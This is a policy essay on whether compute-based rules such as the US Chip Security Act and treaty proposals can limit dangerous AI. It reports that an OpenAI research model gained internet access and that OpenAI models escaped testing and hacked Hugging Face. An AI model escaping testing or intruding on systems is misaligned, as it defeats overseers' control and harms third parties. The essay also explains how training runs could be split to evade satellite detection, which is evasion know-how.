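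In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, who leads the bill in the House, offered a version for the annual defence bill. The text, published by the House, defines covered chips by their export classification and their use in data centres. An H100 in Texas is therefore as much a covered product as one in Johor, but only chips that move abroad need a mechanism. Under a new clause, nothing in the text may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to apply its requirements to covered products in the United States. This clause, like the one on kill switches, is weaker than a prohibition, but that matters less here because the text gives the Secretary powers only over chips that are going abroad or already there.

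Taiwanese factories make most of the chips that end up in Texas, and other companies often build them into servers abroad. Read literally, the trigger would require a mechanism on a chip that changes hands in Taiwan on its way to Texas. The Secretary could probably exempt such shipments, and even without an exemption, the Act would not require the American owner to keep the mechanism running. A smuggler could also exploit the exemption by buying servers from an American reseller, supposedly for use in Texas, and illegally exporting chips that no one had been required to secure.

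American companies do have duties under the Act, but as sellers of chips. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the committee version, companies that need no export licence must still give the Commerce Department information on request if they help to produce, sell or transfer advanced chips. The office expected them to have this information readily available. It estimated that the government's extra work would require ten full-time employees and $12 million up to 2031. It also expected the department to refuse more export licences, which would impose costs on exporters and their foreign customers.

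### How a company could comply

By March 2026, location verification was one of about four options under the Act, alongside periodic audits at the buyer's site, signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, and anything else that the Secretary finds convincing. The bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, which AGORA's *H.R. 3447 Chip Security Act* (2025) summarises, did require location verification before advanced chips could be exported. Supporters often describe the Act as if it still did. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) told lawmakers so the day before the committee vote.

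| Version | What exported chips need | Statements by US companies | Reports of failed checks or tampering | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Location verification | Not mentioned | Required | 180 days |
| August 2025 | A mechanism that permits location verification | Accepted | Required | One year |
| March 2026 | A mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, as far as practicable | Accepted | Required | One year |
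| June 2026 | The same, as far as it fits the Secretary's own recommendations | Accepted, on stricter terms and from more companies | Optional | One year |

The signed statements matter most for American developers. The July 2025 draft introduced them as "certifications" by a company headquartered in the United States, or by its subsidiaries. The company had to show that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips and operated them itself. The amendment that circulated in Congress that August kept this option, and the Congressional Budget Office listed "legal attestations" among the possible mechanisms in the committee version.

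The June text also keeps this option, with two changes. The American company must control the chips' repair and disposal as well as their operation, which closes an obvious route for smuggling chips reported as broken. The Secretary may also accept statements from any other company he or she considers reliable. The drafting is unclear here, because the control conditions mention only American companies and their subsidiaries.

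Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each run 20,000 chips in Johor. The American company could send the Commerce Department a periodic statement that it still has them all. The Malaysian company might have to accept inspectors or weekly location checks, unless the Secretary chose to trust it. The June text allows requirements that differ "by geographical region and by party". This is sensible for catching smugglers, because the American company has executives and assets within reach of American courts and would risk a great deal by lying. But the statement covers only where the chips are and who controls them, so it could be true even if the company used them for a reckless training run.

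Washington also still allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China case by case, according to Faisal. Those chips would need a mechanism too, but they would be in China legally, so there would be no diversion to detect, and their owner could train any model on them.

### What the deadlines and studies are for

If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, the June text would give the Secretary until late July 2027 to recommend mechanisms, until late September to propose regulations, and until the end of the year to require the mechanisms. A second study, of possible improvements, would be due at the end of 2028, with yearly updates for three more years. The Secretary could then take two years to require any improvements, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030. As the bill stood in August 2025, the Secretary had to require the improvements that the study identified, but since at least March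 2026 the wording has been that the Secretary "may" do so. Rehman, who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe before some of these dates, wants Americans to press the department to act long before the deadlines.

The June text lists the purposes of the second study: compliance with export law, detection of diversion, monitoring of smuggling intermediaries, American technology leadership, orderly implementation and industry concerns. Two other annual reports would cover the competitiveness of foreign chips and the use of AI by the Chinese military's rocket force, but no study would cover what American developers train.

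A waiver provision also fits a trade rule better than a safety rule. The Secretary could suspend any requirement after finding, among other things, that it placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness and that ordinary export powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Suspending a trade rule makes sense if buyers are switching to Huawei, because the rule then does little good. But a government that wanted to limit dangerous training would have no reason to lift the limit just because foreign chips were selling well.

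The defence bill's final wording may change again. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that they expected to release the text within days. The bill is unlikely to cover domestic chips, because a requirement to meter computing inside the United States would be a different kind of law from those under discussion. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described the three chip bills that Congress wanted to add as export controls focused on China. The most prominent, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

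### How much computing power the Act would miss

Nobody has published a full map of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier chips but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them, or about 3 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

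Estimating the share in the United States requires combining Epoch's total with other figures. The CAIS Action Fund's 75 per cent refers to computing capacity. CSIS projected 14.3 million chips in the United States at the end of 2025, which would be 71 per cent of Epoch's total.

| Basis of the estimate | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund, share of capacity | 75% | 15% | 10% |
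| CSIS figures for both countries, Epoch's world total | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| CSIS figure for the United States, Epoch's figures for China and the world | 71% | 6% | 24% |

An export-triggered rule would miss between 70 and 75 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. The estimates are fairly close for the United States, whose share matters most here, but differ by a factor of four for the rest of the world. The second and third rows mix counts that may differ in date and definition, and Epoch's figure for China is based on ownership, so some of those chips may be outside China.

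The Act could reach at most the remaining 25 to 30 per cent. It would not cover Huawei's chips, and smugglers would ignore it. If it covered every chip outside the United States and China, and none in China, it would reach between 6 and 24 per cent.

Coverage would also start near zero. The rule would apply to chips that companies move after it takes effect, possibly at the end of 2027, so chips already abroad would be exempt unless someone resold or moved them. If the world's compute doubled every year, chips added after that date would make up half of the total by the end of 2028. The Act would then cover about 5 per cent of the world's compute, based on the CAIS Action Fund's figures and assuming that the share of compute in each country stayed the same. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumed, the Act would cover 7.5 per cent.

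Much of that compute would belong to companies that can certify their own compliance. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are among the largest buyers of AI chips, and American companies probably own most of the 15.7 million chips that Epoch traced. The owners could comply for any of those chips that cross a border by signing a statement.

The same percentage of chips covered can be enough for export control but too low for a limit on training. Export officials do not need to monitor chips in the United States, because China does not have them. A limit on training fails if it leaves out even one large enough cluster. At the H100 speed used earlier, 100,000 chips, less than 1 per cent of those CSIS placed in the United States, can perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. All 14.3 million working together would need about five hours. A rule that covered a quarter of the world's chips would therefore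 give far less than a quarter of the protection of a complete one if the chips left out included those of the leading developers.

### Proposals that would reach chips in Texas

Treaty proposals start from an amount of computing considered dangerous and try to control every chip that could contribute to it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and five would make owners report how they use their compute. Only three include export controls on AI chips. Four would require an authority's approval before a training run, and two of those, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would also license developers or users.

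The 2025 draft treaty goes furthest of the eight and is the only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how such a system could work. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while cameras, power meters, network monitors and on-chip features recorded the chips' activity. If the inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off and let the inspectors confirm they stayed off. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the whole building. An American developer would face these rules as soon as the United States joined, and so would its Chinese competitors.

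FlexHEG would also cover chips in the United States, with fewer inspectors. But it has no legal force, so American developers could buy chips without it unless Congress or a treaty required it.

CNAS's 2024 plan falls somewhere between a treaty and an export rule. It would have put security modules on chips sold in the United States as well as abroad, but the early licences were for exported chips. The modules in American data centres would have gone unused unless a later Congress activated them.

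### What binds American developers now

American developers already face some legal limits, none of which depends on a chip feature. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

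These laws work mainly through disclosure and audit, and none of them caps the size of a training run. California's law defines frontier models by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers count the operations themselves. The fines are also small compared with the cost of training. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a cluster of 100,000 costs $1 million every five hours. A company might still comply to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

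At the federal level, developers have made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could become a serious check on the companies, but because the accord is voluntary, a company that found them inconvenient could leave it.

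OpenAI has voluntarily gone beyond any of these rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

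This is much faster than the chip-level controls that engineers have proposed for the same purpose. An operating licence renewed every week could let a dangerous run continue for up to seven days after a regulator decided to stop it. But only OpenAI can give the order to stop, and it also decides when to start again. Other companies and governments have to take its word that the system works and that OpenAI would use it.

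### Whether a safety measure can spare the leaders

One can conclude from this that American chips do not need governance features, because American law reaches the developers. Chip features are most useful where the law is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot disappear before an investigator arrives, as a shell company in Malaysia can. Courts can demand the developers' records, and employees can report violations. An auditor who reads a developer's safety tests and training plans will learn far more than a location check could reveal. If Congress wanted to cap domestic training runs, it could pass a law and send auditors to enforce it, without giving anyone the remote control over computers that Castro and Vipra feared.

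This argument works well for ordinary domestic regulation. It is less convincing in an emergency, since the state laws act mostly after something has gone wrong. It also doesn't help foreign governments verify what American developers are doing. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an American auditor's report or a promise from OpenAI to press its own halt button. Features on American chips could supply evidence that American law cannot if the United States wanted to convince China that American developers had paused.

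The opposite conclusion is that a rule cannot be called a safety measure if it exempts the leading developers. American companies train the most capable models. The incident that made OpenAI stop training in September involved one of its own research models, and a check for smuggled chips would not have prevented it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which passed the Act, presented it as a way to compete in AI rather than as a limit on dangerous AI. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

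That conclusion is right about the Act's purpose but slightly too harsh about its effects. A working check on exports could keep chips away from a terrorist group or a careless developer abroad, and the Act's register could later help a treaty body. These safety benefits are real, but they are side effects of a rule against smuggling. The Act's text contains no limit on dangerous training, although some advocates say it does.

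Extending the Act to American developers would do little for safety by itself. The definition of a covered chip already includes chips in the United States, so Congress could remove the domestic exemption and replace "exported" with "sold". Every large American data centre would then have to prove that its chips had not gone to China. A safety regulator would learn almost nothing from that, because the chips would be where the regulator expected. To limit what American developers train, Congress would have to require evidence of what the chips compute, which the Act does not require even for exported chips.

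## Whether limits on computing power still limit dangerous AI

If chips could prove what they compute, a regulator would know how many operations went into each training run. That would help prevent dangerous models only if those models took more operations to train than harmless ones. A cap on training fails once developers can build a dangerous model below it. Export controls also assume a link between compute and ability, but a weaker one, because denying chips to China makes sense as long as a country with more chips can do more than a country with fewer.

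Suppose a new algorithm lets every developer get the same result with a sixth of the compute. A developer who obeys a cap on training compute can now train a model that would once have needed six times the cap, so the cap protects people less. But if the United States had ten times as many chips as China, it still has ten times as many, and each chip is now more useful.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

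In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had improved models more than extra compute had in recent years.

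California's law uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, as did the executive order that the White House revoked in 2025. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to the same figure. That change would have exempted most of the 2026 Claude models from the automatic presumption of systemic risk.

The day after Kaplan's article, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. backslashN was thinking of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal in *AI 2040* to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. Publishing better algorithms would be safe under that plan because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, inspectors would have to watch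 far more of them.

Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer techniques would cut this to a third. If so, matching it today would take 10^26 operations, and a cap at that level would still restrain developers of the most capable models.

The disclosure had just led Nesov, an outsider, to halve his estimate of the hardware behind an earlier Claude model, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. A foreign government trying to check an American pause from public information would have the same difficulty estimating compute. So although Anthropic's figures weaken the case for a cap at 10^26, they strengthen the case for meters under any treaty that counts operations.

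The treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation. By Nesov's figures, older chips do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast. If 8-bit and 16-bit operations counted equally, a developer could reach the cap several times sooner on the same chips by using the less precise numbers.

### How quickly a fixed cap ages

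Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress from the yearly drop in compute needed to reach a given level of ability. But models soon get nearly perfect scores on most tests, which makes old and new models hard to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests and models on one numerical scale, so that even models never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

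At that rate, two years after a fixed cap is set, developers can stay under it and still get results that once took 36 times as much compute. The table applies this estimate to the earlier worked example, with the same cap of 10^26 operations and the same chip speed.

| Years after the cap begins | What a run at the cap is worth in year-0 operations | Operations needed to match a year-0 run of 10^26 | H100s needed to match it in 29 days |
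|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 460 |

The last column matters most for detecting cheating. After about 15 months, a secret project could match the original run in a month with 10,000 H100s, roughly the number housed in the smallest site that satellites can identify. After three years, it could do so in a building that looks like a supermarket.

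By the same arithmetic, if China has a tenth of America's compute, it can match an American model about 15 months later, once algorithms have become ten times as efficient. That is consistent with Scott Alexander's estimate of a lead of one to two years. Export controls can therefore keep China behind, but they can't permanently stop it from developing any particular AI capability. This may satisfy an official who wants America to stay ahead, but it shouldn't satisfy one who wants to ensure that China never has a model able to design a pathogen.

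The sixfold figure may be too high for small secret projects. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a cap would weaken by a factor of only 3.5 in two years. But they studied only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and they used runs ten million times smaller than the cap.

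The small scale may explain part of the difference. Many new methods help large runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's invented example, a method makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A secret project with few chips would miss much of that gain, so the table probably overstates how fast the numbers in the last column fall. The country with the most chips would get the full benefit, which gives supporters of denial another reason to care about chips.

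Progress may also have accelerated since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of its models' error in predicting text after pretraining. Since early 2026, that error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in the models' measured abilities has not accelerated to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

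AI is also doing more of the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. If efficiency gains also doubled in speed, a cap would weaken as much in one year as the table shows for two, and those gains would offset a tenfold advantage in chips in about eight months instead of 15.

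### What a count of training operations leaves out

A model can become more capable without a larger training run. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which takes much less compute than training the large model did. A cap on training compute covers only the small model's training, and not the compute used to train the large model, unless regulators trace where the data came from.

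Distillation is a bigger problem for export controls than for a worldwide cap on computing power. If every country obeyed the cap, nobody could legally train a more powerful model to distill from, though models from before the agreement would remain. Under export controls, American companies keep training stronger models and selling access to them. A Chinese developer who collects enough of these models' answers can benefit from American chips without importing any.

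Developers can also use more compute when a model is run, by letting it work on a problem for longer or running many copies at once. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of work per task used in training from models that keep improving far beyond it. The second kind has appeared more recently, and Tillman expects it to make dangerous abilities much harder to test for. A safety tester might give the model an hour on a problem, while a rich user could later give it the equivalent of a year, which a cap on training compute would not count.

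Using a model is also getting much cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Cheaper computing explains little of this decline, since the price of computing fell only about a sixth as fast.

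These prices are for using models, so they can't be multiplied with the sixfold estimate for training. They do suggest that a small group with a stolen or freely published model could do much more with a few smuggled chips than it could in 2025. But heavy use of frontier models still takes a great many chips, and a country with ten times as many can run ten times as many copies of the same model. Computation during use therefore makes a cap on training less effective and strengthens the case for denying access to chips.

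Developers can also spread one training run over distant sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Suppose a model's 500 billion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and each site can send one gigabyte a second, as in the Commerce Department's 2023 example of a limited group of chips. One exchange would take about 17 minutes. If a training step took ten seconds, an exchange after every step would make the run about 100 times slower. But if each site did 500 steps on its own before exchanging updates, the exchanges would add only about 20 per cent to the training time. The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so training is somewhat less efficient.

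Training of this kind would weaken limits on connections between chips, whether an export agency or a treaty body imposed them. A developer could also use it to hide a run from satellites by dividing 10,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but Ansari notes that it does worse when developers split the work among several cloud companies.

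A developer who cheats by splitting a training run across several sites still has to obtain 10,000 chips. If each chip kept the list of contributors that Petrie and Aarne designed, the lists would also show that the sites were part of one run, however far apart they were. Developers with nothing to hide still prefer huge single sites. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

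### Weapons that need little compute

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) think compute was never a good measure of military danger. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. Gupta and Reddie argue that policymakers have become so concerned with large language models (LLMs), such as Claude, that they overlook smaller systems built for war.

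Gupta and Reddie's best example is Ukraine, whose army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small processor about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. They also describe Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. Neither project needs a frontier data centre, so a training cap or a ban on selling H100s wouldn't do much to stop either one.

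This is a serious problem for the official case for export controls, which Washington justified in 2022 by citing China's weapons and surveillance. It is less of a problem for safety advocates, because treaties to cap training are aimed at general systems that might escape control or help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction. Drones that recognise tanks are a separate danger, and a cap can be worth having even if it doesn't cover many weapons. Gupta and Reddie's examples don't show that anyone could build a general model with such abilities on a handful of small processors.

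Gupta and Reddie also explain why the purpose of these rules keeps changing. Officials chose compute because they could measure it, without first defining the harm they wanted to prevent. When the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule, it cited the burden on industry and diplomacy, and it didn't have to show that any particular weapon had become less likely. Later it let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie would instead define weaponisation by a system's intended use or its immediate ability to cause harm, and base controls on regularly updated tests that assess data, algorithms and compute together. Such tests would be harder to administer at customs than a limit on compute.

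### Chatham House's case against relying on chips

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, applies a similar criticism to the race with China. It gives three reasons why chips are no longer a lasting choke point. Smugglers evade export controls through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and designs, as DeepSeek did when it released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. And countries now compete to use AI across their economies, where a small model built for a particular job may be worth more than the largest one.

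The first two reasons conflict, because people would not pay smugglers so much for chips if algorithms were a good substitute. DeepSeek's success shows that a company can do well with limited compute, but companies with more compute can use the same methods. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Chatham House's third reason is stronger, since a country could fall behind at the frontier and still gain more from AI than its rival.

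Chatham House would keep export controls and add thresholds on training compute, limits on how people can query powerful models, and identity checks on cloud customers. A rival would find it harder to evade all of these than any one alone. But better algorithms weaken fixed training thresholds more than they weaken other compute controls. Limits on queries and cloud access are better suited to distillation and heavy use, provided the country hosting the data centres enforces them.

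### Limits that could replace a fixed cap

Governments can revise a compute threshold, and supporters of thresholds expected them to. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using a threshold only as a first filter, to decide which models regulators should know about and test. A filter can be less exact than a cap, because wrongly catching a harmless model means some extra paperwork for the developer rather than a ban. Neither a filter nor a cap catches a dangerous model below the threshold.

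Regulators face pressure both to raise and to lower compute thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. But as algorithms improve, a cap has to fall to keep preventing the same abilities. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, and it would then apply to many more companies and universities.

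Revision may also come too late. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not apply to the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

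Developers have begun to discuss limits based on measures that track ability more closely than computing power does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a much worse score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

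Anthropic would rather test finished models, including their ability to evade monitoring, and measure how much of the company's research AI is doing. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories. These measures should track danger more closely than the number of operations does, but a chip can't produce them by counting. Even FlexHEG could only run tests that somebody else had written, so auditors would have to do more of the work as limits depend more on ability.

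Other proposals would still control compute, but not by the size of a single training run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms, and counts compute for experiments among the inputs to that progress. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this view. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

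*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour, a country with a tenth of the leader's research compute would progress at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed, unless it could copy the leader's ideas. Denying a country chips would therefore also slow the algorithmic progress that supposedly makes chips unimportant. The exponents are rough, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion, which favours limits on research compute, doesn't depend on the exact equation.

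*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies use for research that makes models more capable. In its example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute this way. The proposal would cap that share at 15 per cent from January 2027 and let companies use the rest for customers and safety work. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress would continue at about half its former speed if labour stayed the same. Larsen and Dean estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, which they think is probably not enough.

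A cap on research wouldn't require distinguishing safe runs from dangerous ones, but auditors would need to know what every large group of chips was doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that nearly any limit on AI research short of a shutdown requires this, because a company could otherwise move forbidden work to unmonitored chips. Companies would log each job, and an auditor would check the logs. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in a supplement to their proposal that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

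A complete pause would be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to detect large-scale activity. David (in Somerville, 2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a pause today would mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because tools for telling one kind of work from another aren't ready. Inspectors would have to look beyond the leading developers, which together probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They could look for unexplained power use, but small runs would be hard to find that way. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

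A pause would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes a cap on computing power less effective. Suppose hidden laboratories kept 1 per cent of the world's research compute and, implausibly, all of its researchers. On Tadepalli's formula, efficiency would then improve by about 25 per cent a year instead of sixfold, and a secret project would need more than ten years to get the tenfold gain that now takes 15 months. Stopping only the largest runs while other research continued would bring little of this benefit. Another commenter in the LessWrong thread concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that its pause could not last as long. Plan A is especially exposed to that risk because it would publish every algorithmic advance, which anyone with hidden chips could then use.

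## Whether China and other states would accept governed chips

Inspectors can search for hidden chips only where a government lets them in, and a meter on a known chip is useful only if the other side trusts its readings. A worldwide limit on training therefore depends on whether rival governments would accept chips that report or restrict their own use. The best evidence about China comes from a 2025 dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers.

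### The H20 affair

Nvidia made the H20 weak enough to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 anyway, then relented in July. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s.

By July, officials and lawmakers in Washington were discussing how to track chips. The Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May, and on 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification to make sure advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors that let their makers control them. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia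 Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Its statement said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents, but offered no technical evidence that the chip had any. Supporters of tracking had been telling Congress that the technology was ready, and the regulator now treated such claims as grounds for suspicion.

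Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to control them remotely. Five days later it issued its public statement against kill switches. But a company can't easily prove that a chip lacks such features. Even if it shows a regulator the design, the regulator still has to trust that the finished chips match it.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. The Cybersecurity Law's fine for failing to fix or report a security flaw is at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is trivial for Nvidia, though two data laws that the regulator also cited allow much larger fines. According to Geopolitechs, the greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies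 became wary of buying them. The regulator had not started a review of Nvidia, but Nvidia's customers could see from Micron's case what one might lead to.

State media gave the warning more plainly. On 1 August the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary that asked how it could trust Nvidia and demanded convincing proof that the chips were safe. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, called the H20 unsafe. It also made two complaints that had nothing to do with backdoors, that the chip was outdated and bad for the environment, and reminded readers that they were free not to buy it.

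Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the American ban took full effect. It sold none to customers in China in the next quarter, mainly because of the ban. In the quarter that ended in October, after Washington had lifted the ban, H20 sales were about $50 million. Nvidia blamed the low sales on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

The Trump administration later allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip, but Chinese customers did not return. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" as they tried to develop their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

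### Security fears and industrial policy

The Chinese government had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of the H20, so the affair may not mean that China will refuse any chip a foreign government could track. Bessent and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had publicly called the H20 a fourth-rate product and said that selling it would hold back Huawei. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip then grew sharply, and that China's Commerce Ministry denied having asked for it. If the government wanted Huawei to succeed, it had good reason to steer customers away from the H20 even if it trusted the chip.

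China's security and industrial motives for avoiding foreign chips are hard to separate because both favor buying Chinese ones. The Ministry of State Security recommended Chinese chips as the remedy for foreign backdoors, and an industrial planner would recommend the same. The weak demand for the H200 fits either motive.

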